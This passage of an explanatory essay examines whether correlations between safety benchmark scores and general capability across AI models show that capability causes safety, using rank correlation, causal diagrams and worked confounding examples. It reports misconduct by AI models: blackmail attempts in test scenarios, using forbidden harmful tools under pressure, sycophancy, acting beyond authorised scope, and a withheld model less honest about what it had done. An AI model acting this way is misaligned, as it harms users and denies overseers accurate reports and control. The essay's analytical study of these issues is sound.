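# Can a correlation between safety scores and general capability show that capability makes AI models safer?

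## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Their developers test them for capability, meaning what they can do, and for safety, meaning roughly whether they avoid causing harm. More capable models score higher on some safety tests and lower on others. One might infer from the higher scores that capability makes models safer. If that is right, a developer who builds a more capable model also makes it at least somewhat safer. If it is wrong, the developer still has to do the safety work, and rising scores may lead people to overlook this.

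The question is whether a correlation across models between safety scores and general capability can show that capability causes models to be safer. Answering it requires knowing what goes into the two scores, how researchers compute the correlation, and what else could have produced it.

### Safety, capability and training

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset of questions or tasks paired with a scoring metric, a rule that turns a model's answers into a number. A safety metric is a score from a benchmark designed to measure a safety property, such as refusing to help with a crime. A higher score always means safer here, so if a test counts successful attacks on a model, the safety metric is the share of attacks that failed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a typical example, an index of how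 reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

A safety metric measures only part of what "safety" means. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the company's best-aligned model to date, meaning the one whose behaviour best matches what Anthropic intends. The same document rates the overall risk from the model as very low but higher than for previous models. Both can be true because risk depends on what a model can do as well as what it tends to do, and Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors and works with more autonomy.

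General capability is what a model can do across many knowledge and reasoning tasks. No single test captures that, so researchers compute a capability score, one number per model that summarises its results on several capability benchmarks. One score in use in 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Its units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150). Weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect the index. For example, a developer who optimises for particular benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it is.

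Models acquire both capability and safety in training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a large corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens behavior that scores well.

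Pretraining and post-training can each affect both capability and safety. For example, rewarding a model for solving coding problems in post-training makes it a better programmer. Pretraining can also affect safety. Anthropic believes that the blackmail its models have attempted in test scenarios comes from behaviour learned in pretraining, which post-training did not suppress enough.

A training recipe is the data, objectives and stages that a developer uses to train a model. It does not include the model's size. Size and recipe can vary independently, but models from competing developers usually differ in both, which is a large part of why it is difficult to tell whether capability makes models safer.

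### Rank correlation with five models

Take a model panel, the set of models under comparison, and give each model a capability score and a safety score. The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between the two. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which discards the scores themselves and keeps only the order of the models. Here are five imaginary models, with rank 5 the highest:

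| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When no two models tie, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, exactly opposite orders −1, and orders with no tendency either way a value near 0.

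Because ρ depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure how much safety changes. Safety scores of 71, 70, 73, 72 and 74 for models A to E give a ρ of 0.8, and so do scores of 30, 10, 70, 50 and 95. ρ is also symmetric, so swapping the capability and safety columns leaves it at 0.8. It therefore can't show which of the two influences the other, if either does.

When a panel has few models, a strong correlation can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible safety orders for five models, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about 7% of the time. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they compared two safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The tests had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02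 across 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

### Three claims that lean on the same number

Suppose a large panel of models gives a stable correlation of 0.8. People use such a figure to support a prediction, a judgment about the safety test, or a causal claim. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses high correlations for all three, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

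The predictive claim is that the next, more capable model will score higher on safety. Researchers rely on it when they choose problems, since working on a weakness that will shrink in the next generation anyway is a poor use of their limited time. To support the claim, a forecast must be made before new models come out and prove correct on those models, which must be from outside the original panel. Researchers don't need to know why the pattern holds.

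Even when safety and capability are strongly correlated, the next model can be more capable but less safe. In the example, moving up the capability order one model at a time takes the safety rank from 2 to 1, then 4, then 3, then 5, so it falls in two of the four steps. Some real releases also depart from the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models, its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks, performed about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. OpenAI also saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and adjusted the models' refusals in response. One release does not refute a trend across dozens of models, but a developer planning that release would have been wrong to rely on the trend.

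The measurement claim is that the safety test really measures capability. The claim matters most to developers who report progress and to anyone who reads their reports, because a higher score on a test that mainly measures knowledge and reasoning is weak evidence of safer behaviour. A high correlation is only grounds for suspicion, because if capability did make models safer, a flawless safety test would also correlate strongly with capability.

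Better evidence comes from examining what the scoring rule rewards and which other tests rank the models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues compared rankings using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. They take this as a sign that BBQ accuracy may reflect reasoning.

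Labelling a benchmark "safety" or "capability" does little to show which it measures, because the same test can be given either label. Adversarial NLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using items chosen to fool earlier models. Epoch AI uses it as one of its component benchmarks for general capability, while Ren and colleagues examine it as a test of robustness, a safety property.

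The remaining claim is the causal one, that raising capability would change safety. A regulator deciding whether to require separate safety work from developers of the strongest models needs to know what would happen without that work, and so does a developer setting a safety budget. A forecast is not enough, because it assumes that developers carry on as before, and the decision may change what they do. Supporting the causal claim requires an experiment or a convincing case that nothing other than capability explains the difference in safety.

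People draw causal conclusions from weak correlations as well as strong ones. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between rating and safety is about 0.10, computed from scores, not ranks, and the paper concludes that making models "smarter" does not inherently make them safer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly compares models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks. R², the square of the correlation, is 0.097, so the correlation is about 0.31 in magnitude.

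AISI attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. This is plausible, and AISI's own attempts to break safeguards support it. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. But a weak correlation does not show that capability has no effect. If capability helped models resist attacks, but the developers of the most capable models put less effort into safeguards, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

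### Causes and arrow diagrams

The causal effect of one thing on another is how much the second would change if the first changed and the second's other causes stayed the same. For example, the causal effect of an evening coffee on a person's sleep is the difference between how they sleep after drinking it and how they would have slept that same night without it. Only one of those outcomes happens, so any estimate needs a stand-in for the other. For a language model, the outcome we can't observe is how safe the same model would be if it were more capable but otherwise alike.

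To intervene on something is to set its value from outside rather than observe the value it takes on its own. A barometer's needle falls before rain, so its position predicts rain well. But pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain, so the causal claim about the needle is false even though the predictive claim is true.

Researchers draw causal relations as diagrams of names and arrows. An arrow from A to B means that an intervention on A would change B even if everything else in the diagram stayed fixed. Leaving out the arrow is also an assumption, that A has no direct effect on B. Readers can trace the effects of an intervention by following the arrows forwards from whatever it changes. The arrows usually don't show how large an effect is or whether it is an increase or a decrease.

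Three small diagrams cover most of what can go wrong.

- shoe size ← age → reading score

Children with bigger shoes read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Age is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate without one causing the other. Among children of the same age, the correlation largely disappears.

- rain → slippery road → accidents

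Slipperiness is a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. Someone who compares rainy and dry days only on equally slippery roads will miss much of the harm rain does, because rain does that harm by making roads slippery.

- good food → restaurant survives ← good location

A collider is a common effect of two causes. A restaurant's survival, for example, depends on both its food and its location. Suppose the two are unrelated among all restaurants that open. Among those still in business after five years, they will tend to be negatively correlated, because a restaurant on a bad street probably needed good food to last. Looking only at the survivors creates the correlation. The same problem could arise in a panel of released models if developers decide what to release based partly on capability and partly on safety.

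So it is not safe to hold every available variable fixed. Doing so can remove a misleading correlation, as with age, but it can also hide a real effect, as with slipperiness. The correlations alone are often not enough to tell which kind a variable is, and we also need to know how the data came about.

For language models, the safety property and the safety score need separate places in the diagram:

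- capability → safety property → safety score
- capability → safety score

The arrow from capability to the safety property represents the causal claim. The arrow from capability directly to the score represents measurement overlap, the part of a safety metric that rewards capability because of how the metric is scored. Either arrow could produce the 0.8 correlation, and so could a training recipe that affects both capability and safety.

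Developers cannot raise a model's capability directly. They add parameters, computing time or data, or they change the post-training, and each of these may also affect safety in ways that don't depend on capability. The claim that more capability makes models safer is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how capability is raised. An experiment could test whether the same recipe at ten times the size yields a safer model, but the result might not hold for a model that became more capable through new training data.

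## What correlations across models have found

Most of the evidence on capability and safety comes from comparing existing models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues used dozens of open models and safety benchmarks to measure how closely each benchmark's scores correlate with general capability. They wanted to find out which benchmarks make it easy to present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". Later work takes up the same concern, including *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which audits agent-safety tests.

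### From twelve benchmarks to one number

Ren and colleagues began with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks included school mathematics problems, medical exam questions, common-sense puzzles and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The main analysis covered 26 chat models, which developers fine-tuned to converse and follow instructions. A parallel analysis of models without that fine-tuning gave broadly similar results.

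Some benchmarks are harder than others or spread the models further apart, so the raw columns aren't comparable. The researchers therefore standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Next they gave each benchmark a weight $w_j$ and added up each model's weighted results:

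$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

The total $c_i$ is the model's capability score. The method picks the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights equal to 1. Without that condition, making all the weights bigger would widen the spread. Statisticians call this weighted combination the first principal component. It gives more weight to benchmarks that rank models much as the others do. In the comments under the study's forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a co-author suspected that a plain average would have led to very similar results.

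The capability score captures 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' standardised results. That might sound like evidence of a single ability inside the models, but it mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other. If every pair among $b$ benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, the first principal component would capture this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (b-1)r}{b}$$

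The mean correlation between capability benchmarks in the study is 0.675. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 8.425/12, or about 70%. So we can infer from the 70.8% figure that models which do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the rest, but not why. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer data, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and a positive correlation between every pair.

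In the last step, Ren and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between each safety metric and the capability score. They report the results as percentages, so 82.2% means a ρ of 0.822, and they treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are meant to measure much the same thing and correlate at 81.5%.

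They also correlated the safety metrics with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Many of these estimates came from a standard approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data.

### Strong correlations in both directions

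The table gives a selection of the chat-model results from Ren and colleagues, ordered from the most positive to the most negative.

| Safety test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Moral judgements about everyday situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial NLI | Sentence pairs chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
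| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that another model grades | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Decisions about people from different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Sentences with and without stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreak strings found by automated search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
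| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Questions whose text doesn't settle the answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Text adventures that reward ruthless play | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Users who reveal which answer they prefer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
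| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated back the answer the user prefers. The WMDP rows come from a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, and the study counts each correct answer against the model. One would expect almost any knowledge exam scored this way to have a strong negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues call the direction of the result obvious.

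The correlations in the middle of the table are hard to distinguish from zero. With 26 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test. None of the three bias tests reaches that threshold, and TAP is the only jailbreak test that does, narrowly. The 26 models also aren't independent, since eight belong to the Qwen1.5 family. It is safer to read these rows as showing no clear relationship than as weak evidence that more capable models are more biased or easier to jailbreak.

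Tests that share a label can also correlate very differently with capability. BBQ's ambiguous questions correlate with capability at −37.3%, but the version that supplies the missing information correlates at 76.8%. Adversarial NLI and the jailbreak tests are all classed as robustness tests, but the correlation for Adversarial NLI has the opposite sign to those for the jailbreak tests. Two measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) correlate with accuracy at 95.5% and 20.1%. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody should guess from a test's name or purpose whether it correlates with capability, and their results support this.

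More recent work also suggests that safety is harder than capability to summarise in one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that a single dimension explained 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. Desai and colleagues found that even benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Anyone asking whether capability correlates with safety therefore has to specify which safety property they mean, and often which test of it.

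### From correlation to research advice

Ren and colleagues describe some of these results in causal terms. They write that scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and several other tests can rise "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model or scaling pre-training compute". This is a claim about what would happen if someone changed a model's capabilities or compute, but the researchers only tested finished models. They are more careful in the abstract of the published conference version. There they write that the capability component largely "explains" the variance in many safety benchmarks, which in statistics means only that it predicts the variance.

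The causal wording is probably right for some tests. QuALITY is a reading exam, so making a model better at reading and reasoning would almost certainly raise its score, though a higher score wouldn't show that the model is safer. The claim that raising capability makes models more sycophantic is much less secure, because a very capable model can disagree with its user and the result may depend on how developers fine-tuned these particular models.

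Developers control compute more directly than they control capability scores, but the correlations with compute are still observational. A developer who can afford more compute can often also afford better data and more post-training, and the compute estimate leaves out spending on post-training.

The study makes three formal recommendations. Researchers who create new safety evaluations should report how strongly the scores correlate with general capability. Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that don't simply follow capability. Developers should not claim a safety improvement unless they have made "differential progress", meaning that safety improved by more than general capability would account for. Reporting the correlation takes little effort and requires no view about causes. The last recommendation is sensible even if capability does make models safer, because a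 developer whose safety score rose in step with capability has not shown that its safety work achieved anything.

Ren and colleagues also advise researchers on what to work on. They argue that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates strongly with capability, the property will probably improve in more capable models, so researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist. But elsewhere in the paper they treat a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures capability and not a distinct safety property. If TruthfulQA mostly tests factual knowledge, for example, rising scores give little reason to expect that future models will be honest, and a researcher who stopped working on honesty because of those scores would be making a mistake. The advice only works for benchmarks that capture the safety property, and researchers can't tell from the correlation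 which ones do.

Ren and colleagues explicitly deny that capability makes models safer overall, because more capable models tend to score better on truthfulness but also tend to have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

### A reader's objection

In the forum thread, a reader objected that the correlations mostly reflect how AI has progressed so far. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to use, so they may simply have had more safety work. The reader added that the correlations could change sign. If developers began using unlearning (training that removes chosen knowledge from a model), the hazardous-knowledge tests could start to correlate positively with capability. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

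*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation, 0.880, between capability and release date across 757 models. In a panel like that, anything else that grew over the same years will also tend to correlate with capability, whether or not capability contributed to it.

Ren and colleagues' panel is less exposed to this problem than a reader might expect. Its eight Qwen1.5 models come from one developer and one generation, so later release can explain little of the spread in their capability scores. The models range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, and their scores run from −7.56 to 2.46, about four-fifths of the range of the whole panel. However, the study reports only pooled correlations, so readers can't check whether the pattern within Qwen1.5 matches the pattern across developers. Drawing eight of the 26 models from one family also makes the results less certain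 than they would be with 26 unrelated models. Desai and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole model families when they estimate uncertainty.

The author who replied conceded the main point, agreeing that the correlations do not show a causal connection and that they depend on the choice of capability benchmarks and models. The authors also did not claim that the correlations would hold for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques. The author defended the correlations as a "practical starting point" for asking which safety problems will persist as models scale up. The author also mentioned an idea from an earlier draft, the "model class", meaning the mix of techniques used to build a model, and thought the method made most sense when every model in the panel came from the same class, or even the same family.

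This defence holds up when the correlations are used to decide what to look at first. They are easy to compute, and some are surprising. A researcher about to spend a year trying to raise a benchmark score would want to know that larger models already score higher on it without that work. If the correlation is misleading, the next step of the investigation could reveal it.

The defence gives weaker support for leaving some problems alone. Saying that a problem will or won't persist with scale is a forecast about future models, and the author declined to claim that the correlations carry over to those. The forum post reports that truthfulness followed scale less closely among weaker models, and it predicts a similar change for sycophancy. The study did not check any forecasts against later models.

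Even a successful forecast might not justify the advice, because the forecast assumes that developers carry on as before. If truthfulness improved because developers worked on it more in the more capable models, the improvement could stop once researchers took the rising scores as a reason to work on something else.

Another reader asked about slope, which appears in one of the study's figures but not in its account of the method. The author agreed that even when the correlation is high, scores may barely differ between the weakest and strongest models, and that targeted safety work could then produce much larger gains than added capability. So even if the relationship is entirely causal, a high correlation alone is a poor reason to conclude that scale will solve a problem.

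### A correlation near zero

*PropensityBench* (November 2025) produced different results from the exam-like tests at the top of the table. It places a model in a simulated workplace with a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would do, while the permitted tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for example by mentioning deadlines, lost revenue or plans to replace it. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool.

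Across 12 models the average was 46.9%, with OpenAI's o3 lowest at 10.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 79.0%.

A correlation of about 0.10 across twelve models is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that safety is largely unrelated to capability. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.64. The data are therefore consistent with more capable models being considerably safer under pressure or considerably less safe, but they rule out a very strong correlation like the ones Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS or hazardous knowledge.

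The choice of capability measure also affects the correlation. *PropensityBench* took its capability ratings from LMArena, which bases them on votes for the better answer. Ren and colleagues had instead treated LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark, and found that it correlated with their capability score at 62.1%. If the votes only partly reflect capability, using them as the capability score will tend to pull any real correlation towards zero.

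The correlation could also change with the test conditions, because the models rank in a quite different order without pressure than under full pressure. Without pressure, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in only 3.7% of scenarios, the third-lowest rate of the 12 models. Under full pressure, it used the tool in 77.8%, the second-highest rate.

Comparing models from the same family doesn't show whether more capable models are safer either. Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool less often than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (55.4% vs. 66.5%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% vs. 68.0%).

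### Comparisons from 2026

Small panels of models remain common. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, also tested 12 models. Those that knew more about hazardous biology and chemistry tended to have better defences against misuse, with a rank correlation of 0.557. This suggests that a model can know more and still reveal less, whereas WMDP counts hazardous knowledge itself as unsafe. However, the correlation falls just short of the value of about 0.57 needed to pass a standard significance test with 12 models, and the paper doesn't treat the result as confirmed.

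*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models, with a confidence interval from about −0.82 to 0.41, which includes zero. General-purpose models from Chinese developers score highest on safety, while the three American models are all in the bottom four. The negative correlation may therefore reflect differences between the two groups of developers, or what the benchmark counts as safe, more than it reflects capability. The capability score is also narrow, since results on competition mathematics account for most of the differences between models.

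By contrast, *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models as agents in risky situations and found that frontier models, the most advanced ones available, acted unsafely least often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16.9% of cases, compared with 24.5–47.5% for a group of models tuned specifically for safety and 36.5–52.0% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the study compared groups of models and didn't use a capability score. Frontier models also come from developers with large safety teams, so their lower rates could be due to those teams' work, the models' capability or both.

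Two papers from October 2026 compare models that are more alike. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on capability and harm using human rights scenarios, with higher harm scores meaning safer answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on harm. Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences between developers, and the apparent benefit of capability largely disappears. However, these are only a few pairs of models, and the benchmark's own capability score may not reflect general capability.

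*V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents and finds that models of similar competence can differ greatly in safety. Attacks succeeded substantially less often against Qwen3.8-27B, even though its performance on the benchmark's matching capability tasks was comparable. The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and more so for stronger models than for weaker ones. The paper attributes the difference in safety to post-training that teaches models to recognise and enforce safety limits. That may well be right, but successive releases can also differ in their pretraining data, and comparing the finished models can't separate its effect from that of post-training.

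## Why one correlation fits several causal explanations

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) counted how many of 20 tasks led AI agents to do irreversible damage. The smallest model did damage on seven tasks, while each of the four most capable models did so on one. Several models in between did damage on two or three. The paper does not claim that capability reduces danger, because the models also differ in family, training data and alignment method.

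At least five explanations would fit a correlation between safety scores and general capability. They can all be true at once, and some of them predict that a more capable version of the same model would be no safer.

- capability → safety property

A more capable agent may realise that a command will delete files nobody can restore, and so not run it. In this case, capability makes the agent safer. But capability could also make an agent less safe, if it makes the agent better at getting around whatever blocks its task.

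- capability ← safety training → safety property

Safety training can also change a model's scores on capability tests. For example, an agent that has learned to ask permission may leave more tasks unfinished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says developers have to find the line between a model that stays within scope and one that gives up too easily (*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint). Safety training could also raise both safety and capability scores by teaching the model to follow instructions more exactly.

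- capability ← shared training → safety property

A developer with more money, better data and more staff can improve capability and safety separately. The causal diagram has the same shape as the one for safety training, but here the developer works on both capability and safety.

- capability → safety score

Safety scores can correlate with capability because of measurement overlap, where a safety test also measures capability. For example, a weak agent that deletes files because it mistyped a command will lose marks on a test of whether agents respect limits.

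- capability → inclusion in the panel ← safety property

Developers decide which models to release, and researchers decide which of those to test. If either decision depends on both capability and safety, inclusion in the panel is a collider, meaning a variable that both of them affect. Studying only the included models can then create a correlation between capability and safety or hide one.

### What a correlation implies about causes

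In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for inferring causes from correlations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the principle is that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or an earlier common cause produces both. In the second case, the two events become independent once we know whether the common cause occurred. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one event from the other.

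His example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but they are both ill on 7.3%. On the nights with bad food, both fall ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8. So once we know that the food was bad, learning that he is ill doesn't change the probability that she is.

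The principle gives a reason to look for a causal explanation of a stable correlation between capability and safety, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct. Finding a variable that makes the correlation disappear when held fixed doesn't show this either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that a variable can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. It could be a mediator instead. If capability made agents safer only by helping them recognise dangerous commands, the correlation would vanish among agents that recognise them equally well, even though capability was the cause. Conversely, if there are two common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation that the other produces, so a variable can be a common cause without making the correlation disappear.

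The principle also requires the two events to be distinct. If a dartboard has a small region inside a larger one, any dart that lands in the small region also lands in the larger one, so the two outcomes correlate, but neither causes the other. Safety and capability scores can overlap in the same way. Epoch AI's index includes Adversarial NLI, so correlating the two would partly correlate Adversarial NLI scores with themselves.

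To keep causal claims apart from predictive ones, it helps to have separate notation for them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable from outside and See(X = x) for observing its value. With C for capability and S for safety, the two quantities are

$$E[S \mid \text{See}(C=c)] \quad \text{and} \quad E[S \mid \text{do}(C=c)]$$

The left-hand quantity is the average safety of the models that happen to have capability c. The right-hand quantity is the average safety we would get if we set every model's capability to c and let only the features that respond to capability change with it. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, compares this to an experiment by "Lady Nature", who can change one thing directly, without the other changes people would have to make to bring it about. A correlation across finished models is evidence about the left-hand quantity,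 and we need further assumptions to use it as evidence about the right-hand one.

### Three worlds with a correlation of 0.6

A worked example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Let T be shared training, meaning whatever in a developer's data, money and effort improves both capability and safety. T, capability and safety are standardised, so one unit of each is one standard deviation across the panel. In each equation, the noise is unrelated to the other terms on the right-hand side.

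- World A: S = 0.6C + noise
- World B: C = 0.8T + noise, and S = 0.75T + noise
- World C: C = 0.8T + noise, and S = −0.2C + 1.0T + noise

In World A, capability makes models safer. In World B, capability has no effect on safety, but the same training improves both capability and safety. In World C, capability makes models less safe, but more capable models have also had more of the training that makes them safer.

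The correlation between C and S is 0.6 in all three worlds. With standardised variables, the coefficient in World A is the correlation. In World B, C and S are connected only through T, so the correlation is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In World C, the correlation is the direct effect plus the part that comes through T, or −0.2 + (1.0 × 0.8) = 0.6.

| World | Correlation of C and S | Average S of models observed at C = 1 | Average S if C is set to 1 |
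|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

If developers kept working as they had before, a forecaster could predict safety scores from capability equally well in all three worlds. But a regulator who assumed World A while living in World C would expect greater capability to make models safer when it actually makes them less safe.

Testing more models wouldn't distinguish the three worlds. If the variables are normally distributed, all three produce the same scatterplot of capability against safety, apart from random variation. Rank correlations wouldn't distinguish them either, since they would be about 0.58 in each world.

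A developer in World C could also draw the wrong conclusion from its own experience. If it increased shared training by one unit, capability would rise by 0.8 and safety by 1.0 − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.84. The developer would see both improve and might well credit capability for the safety gain, even though the rise in capability reduced that gain from 1.0 to 0.84.

All three worlds are special cases of one equation:

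$$S = bC + gT + e$$

where b is the causal effect of capability with training held fixed, g is the effect of training with capability held fixed, and e is noise unrelated to either. Suppose a researcher has no measure of T and fits a line predicting S from C alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of C and S divided by the variance of C. Substituting the equation for S gives

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(C,S)}{\text{Var}(C)} = b + g\,\frac{\text{Cov}(C,T)}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

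because the covariance of C with the noise is zero. With standardised variables, this becomes

$$\text{slope} = b + gr$$

where r is the correlation between capability and training. The researcher wants b but gets b + gr. Statisticians call the extra term, gr, omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if training has no effect on safety or is uncorrelated with capability. For AI agents, the first condition looks doubtful. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced their vulnerability substantially more than general capability scaling alone would predict.

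The formula also allows a wide range of values for b when the correlation is 0.6. Capability and training together explain a share of the variance in safety equal to 0.6² + g²(1 − r²), which can't exceed 1. If r is 0.8, then g must lie between about −1.33 and 1.33, so b could be anywhere from −0.47 to 1.67. Narrowing that range requires information about training.

A correlation of zero is just as ambiguous. If the weight on T in World C falls from 1.0 to 0.25, the slope becomes −0.2 + (0.25 × 0.8) = 0, so capability and safety are uncorrelated even though raising capability by one unit still lowers safety by 0.2. The near-zero correlation in *PropensityBench* would fit this world as well as one where capability makes no difference.

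### Models that never reach a panel

Researchers can usually test only the models that developers make available. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Mint was better than the company's earlier models at completing hard tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on alignment. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released another model instead nearly two months later.

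The released models give a more favourable picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.2, the next Astra model released, performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A panel of released models would therefore show safety improving and then staying roughly level, because it would leave out the model that was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and clearly less well aligned.

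If developers don't release a capable but less safe model, the correlation between capability and safety among released models will usually be more positive. Other release rules can make it more negative. Suppose developers build nine models, one for each combination of capability and safety levels, where each level is low, medium or high and scored 1, 2 or 3. The correlation across all nine models is zero.

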